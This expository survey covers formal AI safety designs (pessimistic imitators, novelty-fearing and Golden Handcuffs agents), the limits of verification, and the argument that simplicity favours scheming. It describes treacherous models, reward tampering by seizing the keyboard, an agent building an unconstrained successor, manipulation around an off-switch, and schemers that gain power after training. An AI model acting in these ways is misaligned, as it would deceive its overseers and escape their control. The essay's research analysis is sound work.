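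The proof of Theorem 1 shows that ξ gives the simple policy π* at least 2^-Δ of its probability, which sets a lower bound on the probability of strange behaviour. The pessimistic imitator sets an upper bound instead. If the demonstrator would never press a certain button, an agent with a finite KL budget relative to that imitator won't press it either.

The doubles from that proof, which imitate people until an event E and then follow π*, can't help the agent here, because adding a model to the top set can only lower the minimum. Instead, they make the imitator ask for help. Suppose the true model has almost all the posterior weight. A double whose description is Δ bits longer than the true model's is in the top set if 2^-Δ is at least α. When E happens, the double's predictions differ from the true model's, so the imitator asks for help, and the demonstrator's choices then remove the double's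 weight. Only finitely many events have descriptions short enough to cause this, so these requests eventually stop.

The proof that the true model stays in the top set covers only evidence from actions that the demonstrator chose. If the learner also treated the agent's actions as the demonstrator's, as ξ does in Theorem 1, the agent's behaviour could push the true model out of that set.

The agent must also be able to decline to act. When the models disagree completely, ν_α is zero for every action, so every policy has infinite KL divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero utility to any history the agent leaves unfinished, so that it acts whenever its budget allows. They also suggest having people take over when it doesn't act. They summarise the resulting principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

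### The cost of a long description

Under the program-length prior, the weight of the true model is at least 2^-K, where K is the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. The safe value of α therefore depends on how many bits it takes to describe that policy. For K = 100 and δ = 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The table sets w to 2^-K and α to δw, and compares the resulting query bound with Hutter's bound on the prediction error of ξ.

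| Bits to describe the demonstrator | α must be below | Bound on Σθ³, per available action | Bound on the total error of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10³¹ | 14 nats |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 6 × 10¹²⁷ | 69 nats |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 3 × 10¹²¹¹ | 693 nats |

Each extra bit adds 0.693 nats to the bound for ξ but multiplies the query bound by 16. One factor of 2 comes from 1/w and three come from α⁻³. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

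They argue that initial training can make up for a low prior weight on the true model. The imitator could watch the demonstrator for a while before acting, then use the resulting weights as its new prior. If models with half of the remaining weight predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight doubles each time, and 100 observations offset 100 bits. But this fails if the wrong models make their mistakes one at a time.

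Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described such a case when Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, presented the imitator on a forum (michaelcohen 2021, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*). There are N models, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one bad model dissents and the rest predict correctly. The decisions all look alike to the imitator, so it has to ask for help on every one. If the models start with equal weight w, that is 1/w queries, or about 10³⁰ for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

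Cohen agreed that the number of queries could grow this fast but found the case implausible. He argued that, at the start, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would get a typical observation wrong, so it would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano replied that this stage does not last. A competent model that will deviate once makes almost no errors before then, so early data can't remove it.

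In the same discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to reduce the number of queries. Suppose there are two actions, all the models are deterministic, the true model has prior weight of at least p, and harmful models have a total prior weight of at most m. The imitator acts if all the remaining models agree, or if the models favoring one action outweigh the rest by more than m, which is too large a lead for the harmful models to have created. Otherwise it asks for help. The number of queries is then roughly log(1/m) + m/p.

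If the harmful models together are about as probable as the true one, m/p is about 1 and the logarithm dominates. The number of queries then grows linearly with the demonstrator's description length, rather than exponentially. Christiano accepted the result for deterministic demonstrators, but thought that m/p might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He wrote that with models of a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it.

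### Choosing α and computing the top set

Designers don't know w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general guidance on estimating it. If designers think the demonstrator takes 90 bits to specify when the true figure is 100, then α/w is about 10 and the theorem gives no guarantee. If they guess 110, the guarantee holds, but the query bound is 2³⁰ (about a billion) times what it would be with the correct figure. An explicit program for the demonstrator would give a safe estimate, but designers who had one would not need to learn an imitator.

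Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of α by using the same top set as a guardrail, which rejects an action if any model in the set assigns too high a probability to harm. Their simulated agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden settings, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward passed a threshold. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Explosions were rare when α was close to 0, but the agent earned little because the guardrail rejected almost every action. For a failure probability of 1% with 1,024 equally likely settings, α has to be below 0.00001, which is near the cautious end of its range.

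The assumption that the true policy is among the models is also doubtful when the demonstrator is a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that including the true policy is infeasible in many contexts. They suggest that a good approximation to the demonstrator might be enough, but they have no proof.

Even with a suitable α, nobody can compute the top set for a rich class of models. At 100 bits, it could contain up to 10³² models. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior, since a model with a tiny weight may determine the minimum. Cohen and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained in this way. They thought an ensemble of models might be a step towards it. But without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities, they were reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is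 possible.

### Related methods since 2025

The closest practical methods keep only some parts of the pessimistic imitator. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines a small number of models, k, and assumes that at least s of them are safe. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whatever the other models do.

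This bound uses a count of safe models instead of a prior weight, so it does not depend on description length. In a small test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures, so picking a source at random would give a tainted image a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no tainted images for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with the text's length, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain.

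In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that uses no posterior and asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that both the number of queries and the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The agent needs a measure of distance between situations, and what it learns in one situation must carry over to nearby ones.

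Here the bound on the total shortfall grows as the number of steps to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps.

Roboticists already use disagreement between models to decide when a robot should ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot requests intervention when the policies in an ensemble disagree or when it estimates a low chance of completing its task. The method is only as reliable as these two signals. If every policy makes the same wrong prediction in a new situation, there is no disagreement and the robot carries on.

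### Whether imitation limits ability

A system that avoids everything its demonstrators would never do will also avoid useful things that no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The KL budget allows some improvement, because it lets an agent consistently match a person's rare best efforts. But the agent cannot use even a very good method if the demonstrator gives it probability zero.

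*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post, offers another reply. It argues that as technology advances, developers could run a faithful imitation of a trusted researcher faster, and so get an effectively superhuman researcher whose values they have reason to trust.

Unlike a person, a fixed copy of someone's past behaviour doesn't keep learning from experience. If developers add a separate learning process, the system is no longer purely an imitator, and the argument for trusting it has to cover that process too. The pessimistic imitator does keep learning, but only from the demonstrator's answers. If it runs a thousand times faster than the person it imitates, then in the minute it waits for an answer, it could have done a thousand minutes of that person's work.

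## The case for a reward-seeking agent that fears novelty

An alternative to imitation is to let an agent seek reward by its own methods, but make it expect the worst from anything that has never happened before. The guarantee then depends on the complexity of events. The shorter the program that recognises an event, the easier it is to ensure that the agent won't be the first to cause it.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

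*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose hypotheses are world-models. Each world-model gives the probability of every observation and reward after every history and action. At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the fewest top-ranked models whose combined weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designers choose. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

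A mentor, who may be a person, can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to hand over control, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It hands over control if that reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero for every policy.

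The safety result relies on the rule about zero. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designers keep real rewards above some positive minimum. But the agent's hypotheses include worlds in which reward stops. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a world identical to μ until an event E happens, after which the reward is always zero. Like the doubles in the proof of Theorem 1, μ_E can't lose weight relative to μ until E happens. If μ_E is among the worlds the agent has kept, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then either find a better plan or hand over.

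Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E × w),

where w is the prior weight of μ, and c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. Under a program-length prior, c_E is at least about 2^-(K(E)+d), where d is the length of the connecting code. (A program must be able to recognise E within the time and memory allowed to the world-models.) The proof uses the stock-price argument from the pessimistic imitator to show that the weight of μ probably never falls far below w.

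Suppose K(E) + d is 40 bits, the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then β must be within about 10⁻³¹⁵ of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that mentor-led training can raise w. But training can't raise c_E, which stays fixed until E happens. Even if training raised w to one half, β would have to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

They also prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of handing over tends to zero, but they give no rate for either. They argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would do better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This may be true, but the safety bound requires values of β very far from 0.99.

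One example shows a gap in what the safety theorem covers. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer testing the coin for a slight bias will eventually be 99% certain that it isn't fair. This would have been unlikely if the mentor had made every choice. The theorem still applies to the event "the observer becomes 99% certain", so when β is close enough to 1, the mentor will almost always make the final toss. The agent can therefore create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor has an effect it would otherwise be unlikely to have.

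Cohen and Hutter offer another informal argument, about an agent that tampers with its reward. Suppose someone types the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one world-model that fits the data, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In another, it depends on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models judges each action by the lower of their estimates, and seizing the keyboard earns little reward in the model based on satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that this argument is conclusive.

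### An agent with a lot to lose

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a stronger guarantee from a simpler design, the Golden Handcuffs agent. It averages over possible worlds instead of planning for the worst one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds in which rewards can be as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent estimates that change could bring only a small gain but a very large loss.

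The agent judges a policy by its expected discounted reward. A reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k times its size, with γ slightly below 1, and a factor of 1 − γ keeps the total between −L and 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks ahead by about 100 steps. Here ξ is a Bayes mixture over environments only, with a program-length prior. The policy with the highest expected value under ξ is the optimising policy. An agent that always followed it would be a version of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. The Golden Handcuffs agent follows it except in two situations:

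- If the value of the optimising policy is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random times, which become rarer, a mentor takes over for a longer spell, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

Suppose ξ gives probability p to the reward being −L at every step from now on. If that doesn't happen, the value is at most 1. The overall value is therefore at most

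(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough to bring in a mentor. With a larger L, a smaller chance is enough. To prove that a mentor takes over whenever something new happens, we need to show that ξ always gives permanent loss a large enough probability at such moments.

### Measuring how new a moment is

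The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts exactly at the present moment. Vovk and Pavlovic introduced the idea as "time complexity" in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016). *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit N" needs more bits as N grows, but "the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver who reaches that exit hasn't seen the bridge yet.

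The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that halts at that moment. When E happens for the first time, "halt when E happens" is one such program, so the stopping complexity is at most K(E) plus a constant. Even if recognising a catastrophe takes a very long program, the moment it begins has low stopping complexity if it begins with the first use of a command that a short program can recognise.

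Few moments are this new, because a program halts at most once as it reads a given history, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. Andreev and colleagues note that fewer than 2ⁿ moments in any history therefore have a stopping complexity below n. However long an agent runs, it will meet fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below 10 bits.

The proof uses a closely related quantity, the stopping probability M_stop, which is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the present moment. If the shortest program that does so has k bits, M_stop is at least 2^-k, and other programs can only add to it.

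### Why a new event brings in a mentor

Take any program p that computes an environment, and any program q that reads a history and may halt at some point. With g bits of fixed code, we can combine them into a new environment that does the following:

- it runs p to produce observations and rewards, while q reads the history as it grows;
- once q halts, it pays −L at every step.

Now write a program by choosing every bit at random. With probability 2^-g, it begins with the fixed code, and the remaining bits supply a random p and a random q. The chance that this q halts exactly at the end of the history h is M_stop(h). The combined environment matches p until q halts, so after any history h, ξ gives a probability of at least

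2^-g × M_stop(h)

to the reward being −L from now on. This is nearly the same construction as in Theorem 1 on KL limits, but there the hypotheses that change at E made strange behaviour affordable, and here they make it unattractive.

If we put this probability into the earlier formula, the value of the optimising policy is at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^-g × M_stop(h). It is −1 or less whenever

M_stop(h) ≥ 2^(g+1) / (L + 1),

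and a mentor then takes over. This is Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 5. The theorem also covers the action that the agent is about to take. If adding an action to the history would push the stopping probability over the threshold, that action has a value of −1 or less. The optimising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

For example, suppose L = 999 and a new event's stopping program and the fixed code total 8 bits. The chance of permanent loss is then at least 1/256, so the value is at most −2.9 and a mentor acts. If they total 12 bits, the chance of loss is only guaranteed to be at least 1/4,096. The value could then be as high as 0.76, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent acting.

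Corollary 6 states the result in terms of events. There is a constant C, which doesn't depend on the event or on L, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor does. This follows because the stopping complexity is at most K(E) plus a constant when E first happens, so the stopping probability is at least 2^-K(E) divided by a constant. A large enough L puts that above the threshold.

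Unlike the 2020 bound, this one has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the length of the true environment's description. It holds for every history because it concerns only ξ's predictions. Although a designer who could write a program for E could forbid E directly, the corollary is useful because one value of L covers every event whose program is up to a given length, including events nobody has thought of.

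If the mentors have short programs, then the event "the agent takes an action that every mentor would assign probability zero" also has a short program. With a large enough L, the agent never takes such an action, which matches the main property of the pessimistic imitator.

The corollary also covers repeated events. The optimising policy cannot cause the nth occurrence of E unless n × (log₂(n+1))² is greater than L × 2^-(K(E)+C). We can use this to work out how long a mentor keeps control after something new has happened. The event "E has happened at some point" occurs at every step from E onwards, and its program is only slightly longer than the program for E. If L only just meets the condition for this longer event, the mentor is sure to keep control for one step, and if L is 1,024 times larger, for 37 steps. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that a mentor could use the handover to take precautions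 or shut the agent down, but one step may be too little time for that.

### What the guarantee costs

A large L makes the agent hand over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 3 limits how often, provided that real rewards are never negative and the true environment has prior weight w. The expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or less is then at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

To derive the bound, suppose ξ gives probability α to the next reward being negative, and it isn't. The evidence for the true environment over ξ then grows by at least α nats on average. By Hutter's bound on prediction error, it can't grow by more than ln(1/w) nats in total. The probabilities that ξ gives to a negative next reward therefore add up to at most ln(1/w) on average over the agent's whole life. For the reward k steps ahead, the total is at most k times as large, and averaging over the discounted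 future turns k into a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The value can fall to −1 only if the discounted average of these probabilities is at least 1/L, so dividing the total by 1/L gives the bound.

Suppose designers want protection against events for which K(E) + C is 40 bits. Then L must be at least 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹². If γ is 0.99 and it takes 1,000 bits to describe the environment, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and ln(1/w) is 693. The bound is then about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 2.4 billion years at one step per second.

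This is an upper bound, so the agent may hand over far less often. But for any agent that runs for fewer steps than this, the bound allows a mentor to choose every action. The theorem shows that safety handovers eventually become rare, but with these figures it shows nothing about the agent's behaviour within any realistic lifetime. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the bound, while each extra bit in the description of the environment adds only a thousandth. The pessimistic imitator's query bound instead grows exponentially with the length of the demonstrator's description.

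Some of this drawback is unavoidable. The trivial event "a step has passed" happens for the nth time at step n. By the formula for repeated events, the optimising policy therefore cannot act at step t unless t × (log₂(t+1))² is greater than L × 2^-(K+C), where K is the complexity of this event. Every early moment is new in this sense, because "halt at step 5" is a very short program. The table assumes, for illustration, that K + C is 20 bits. The upper bounds use the same γ and environment as before.

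| K(E) + C, in bits | Least number of steps before the optimising policy can act | Upper bound on expected safety handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 6,500 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 | 2.4 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 120 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10⁴⁰ |

The two bounds are very far apart, and the true figure could be anywhere between them. But the lower bound alone restricts which events the corollary can cover. If the optimising policy is to start acting within ten trillion steps, then whatever the value of C, L can only be large enough to cover events whose programs are at most 54 bits longer than the trivial event's. "The agent has reached step one million" would probably qualify, but "The agent's next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House" would almost certainly not. Protection against most catastrophes therefore depends on whether something much simpler happens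 for the first time at the same moment.

Random handovers add to the mentors' workload. In Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule, a handover begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, these handovers alone put mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of exceptions to this in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). This improves on the 2020 agent, which had no rates, but the full bound on the agent's shortfall contains a factor of about L². With one mentor and L = 2⁴⁰, the bound is uninformative until T is about 4 × 10⁸².

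### Harmless novelty, successors and computation

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. If an outcome is simple to recognise and no mentor can achieve it, a large L stops the agent from achieving it too. The constraint that prevents a medical agent from causing a new kind of epidemic might also prevent it from curing a disease for the first time. More capable or more adventurous mentors would help, but designers would then need evidence that those mentors are safe.

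The guarantee also assumes that mentors never cause the bad event. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor starts from whatever situation earlier actions have produced, as in the coin example. A person who would never cause an accident from a normal start might cause one after taking over a car at high speed.

Another gap is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor. Building the first successor would be unprecedented, so the corollary would apply if a short program could recognise that event. But a successor might be just code in a file, and it's hard to see how a short program would distinguish it from other code.

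The design has one advantage over some earlier proposals for agents that people can switch off. The optimising policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no reason to prevent a handover. An agent that plans as if its off-switch did nothing has a similar property, but Ebtekar and Cohen point out that it may learn that people expect the switch to work, which gives it a reason to manipulate them. They expect the Golden Handcuffs agent to be more robust because its own value estimate triggers the handover, but they don't prove this.

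No program can compute the agent's policy, because it depends on ξ. Cohen and Hutter show how to restrict the prior to worlds that run within a time limit, which still protects against events that a program can recognise quickly. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the resulting algorithm would still be very slow, and that experiments are needed to find out whether any practical version is both safe and useful.

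Hutter and Ebtekar belong to the core team of AIXI Labs, a non-profit that aims to adapt such ideas to agents built on language models. When AIXI Labs announced its plans, one reader objected that AIXI and advanced AI solve different problems. The reader argued that AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour and favour training methods for which the signal works. If that is right, more capable systems need not come to resemble AIXI. The handcuffs might not restrain them either, since there is no obvious reason why a network that has only received rewards between 0 and 1 would predict a reward of −L.

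### Complexity and the limits of verification

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses K to argue that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour. A string x records an input, the AI system's output and a policy, meaning a rule the output must obey. P(x) is the statement that the output complies. A verifier is a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, a given verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x), and K(x) is greater than n". The proof adapts the Berry-paradox argument that K is uncomputable, using a short program that searches through proofs instead of strings.

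The theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't use P. The system can't prove "K(x) is greater than n" for any string, safe or unsafe, a result Chaitin published in 1974. Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity doesn't follow, because certifying a case requires only a proof of P(x). For example, if the rule is that x must begin with a 0, half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. Most of them have complexity close to their length, but a verifier can certify each by reading a single bit. Whenever a program can decide whether a case complies, running that program provides the proof, however complex the case is.

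Some rules can't be completely verified. For example, if an AI system outputs programs that must never delete a file, whatever their input, no sound verifier can certify every program that complies. This follows from classical undecidability results and doesn't depend on the complexity of individual cases. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That may be good practice, but it wouldn't avoid the limit Hasan describes, because the verifier's formal system by definition contains no proof for the cases it can't certify.

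## The case that short descriptions favour unwanted goals

There are three arguments that the goals people want an AI system to have take more bits to specify than goals they don't want, so a learner that prefers short programs is likely to end up with the wrong ones. The arguments cover different cases, in which the system infers its goal from human behaviour, acquires it during training, or receives it from designers as a reward function.

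### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

To get people more of what they want, an AI system has to know what that is. It could try to infer this from their behaviour, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning, but people make mistakes. When someone loses a game of chess, an observer who sees only the moves can't tell whether the player wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

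Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe a person with two functions in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The reward function R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

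Every policy has many compatible pairs, including three degenerate ones:

- **Indifferent:** the planner ignores the reward and always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- **Fully rational:** the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- **Fully anti-rational:** the planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

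In the chess example, the first pair describes a player who wanted nothing, the second describes a player who wanted to make exactly those losing moves, and the third describes a player who hated all of them.

We might hope that a program-length prior would reject such pairs as contrived. But Mindermann and Armstrong prove that they are almost as short as any compatible pair can be. Take any compatible pair (p, R). A short program can apply p to R, which gives π, so

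K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

Given π, another short program can build a degenerate pair, for instance by writing a planner that ignores its input and returns π. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

Adding the two inequalities shows that a degenerate pair is at most c = c₁ + c₂ bits longer than (p, R). Since (p, R) can be any compatible pair, including the shortest, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum.

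Reversing the reward takes just as few bits. Let −p be the planner that maps each reward to the policy p produces for the negative of that reward. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding the two minus signs turns a sensible account of a person into one in which they want the opposite of what they seem to want and systematically fail to get it.

All compatible pairs make the same predictions, so by the rule for posterior ratios, observing more behaviour cannot change their relative weights. If the two minus signs add 10 bits to the description, the odds between R and −R can never exceed about 1,000 to 1. A wrong guess can also lead to a large shortfall in reward. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function for which the shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

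The size of c depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the one-symbol program "0" encodes the sensible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore state their result for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a function or finding a maximum take few bits to express. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

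Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose entire program we know. The agent keeps pressing one button. If an outsider flips a switch, it presses a second button instead, until the switch is flipped back. Three accounts of what the agent wants fit this program exactly. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

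### Whether the sensible pair could be the shortest

By the argument so far, the sensible pair could still be the shortest by a few bits. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it determines how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get such details right, but a degenerate pair doesn't, because its shortfall is the same everywhere. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that individuals change their minds about it, so choosing a pair involves decisions that behaviour alone can't settle.

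One forum commenter accepts the proof but not the conjecture, pointing out that a sensible pair can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for π may be one that runs p on R. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few more bits.

The writer also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. Someone could instead propose an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens, and similar reasoning would show that this theory takes only a few more bits to describe than the best physical theory. But most people don't conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics.

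Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy π. Splitting π into a planner and a reward is a further step, which he regards as a way of interpreting people rather than a fact about the world. He agreed that the conjecture has much weaker formal support than the proof, but argued that a sensible planner-reward pair gives us both the policy and a full account of the person's biases. The pair is therefore at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. This makes it longer than the policy alone, unless there is a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one.

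This last point is weaker than it looks, because a derivation can be short to state but impossible to carry out. "Find the shortest program for this behaviour and read off its reward" takes only a few words, but nobody can do it, since K is uncomputable. Past failures are therefore little evidence about whether a short derivation exists. On the other hand, the reply works only if the human mind divides neatly into a planner and a reward, which its writer doubts. He expects a mature theory of the mind to have many components, and people to argue about which of them count as goals.

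Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, it is at most c bits shorter than its reversal. A learner that picks the shortest pair would then get the right answer, but a Bayesian learner would always leave some weight on the reversal.

Extra assumptions can rule out some unwanted rewards. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested drawing these assumptions from everyday choices. For example, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab themselves, which rules out the anti-rational pair. Armstrong replied that many other unwanted rewards would remain, some shorter than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the right reward by hand. The reader countered that each example removes large groups of rewards at once. Neither estimated how many bits of assumptions would be needed.

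Mindermann and Armstrong are not pessimistic about finding such assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, and an AI system might need only a few of them. A system that only imitates people avoids the problem, because it needs to learn the policy π but not to split it into a planner and a reward function.

### Short goals and scheming

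A goal can also emerge from training without anyone specifying it. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score. A network that scores well may be pursuing the goal its developers intended, or it may be scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later for some other goal.

In 2022, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, about which of these SGD would be more likely to produce. He warned that researchers understand very little about which kinds of network SGD tends to produce, so he considered two scenarios. In one, the outcome depends heavily on the path that training takes. In the other, training leads to much the same kind of model whatever the path, and the simplicity of the final model matters more.

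For the second scenario, Hubinger uses a rough formula:

length of the model ≈ length of its world-model + length of its planning procedure + length of its goal.

He assumes the first two terms are the same for every candidate. A model that pursues the intended goal has to contain that goal, however long its description is. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well now and gain power later. SGD can therefore produce a schemer whose goal has a very short description.

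The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), examines this argument and finds that people use "simple" in several senses:

- **Re-writing simplicity** is the length of the code we would need to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity.
- **Parameter simplicity** is how few of the network's own parameters the algorithm uses.
- **Trivial simplicity** is just high prior probability. If any of a thousand townspeople might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

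Trivial simplicity can't be a reason to expect schemers, because calling them simple in this sense just means they are probable. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because it doesn't depend on the choice of programming language and because parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to work with. A simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses that can raise the network's score. He finds this the most convincing reason for SGD to favour simplicity.

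He separates the simplicity argument from two counting arguments. The strict counting argument is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well in training, so unless there is some further argument, SGD probably selects a schemer. The hazy counting argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relies mainly on the hazy version, because SGD might actively favour one kind of model over the other. (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.)

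Under a program-length prior, the weight of a class of models is the sum of its members' weights, so it depends on how many members there are as well as how long their descriptions are. Suppose there are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible schemers, each with a 50-bit goal. If we leave out the parts that all models share, the schemers' total weight is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰. This is about 1,000 times the weight of a single honest model with a 20-bit goal (2⁻²⁰). But honest models may come in many versions too, so we would need both totals to compare the classes.

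### How many bits a schemer saves

Carlsmith makes two estimates of the saving. The first is based on the number of parameters needed to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most about a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, the schemer would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

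This overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty too. To do well in training, it has to understand what its trainers want. So the comparison should count only what it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be the more complex idea, but it's not clear that a mind with both ideas needs more parameters to pursue it.

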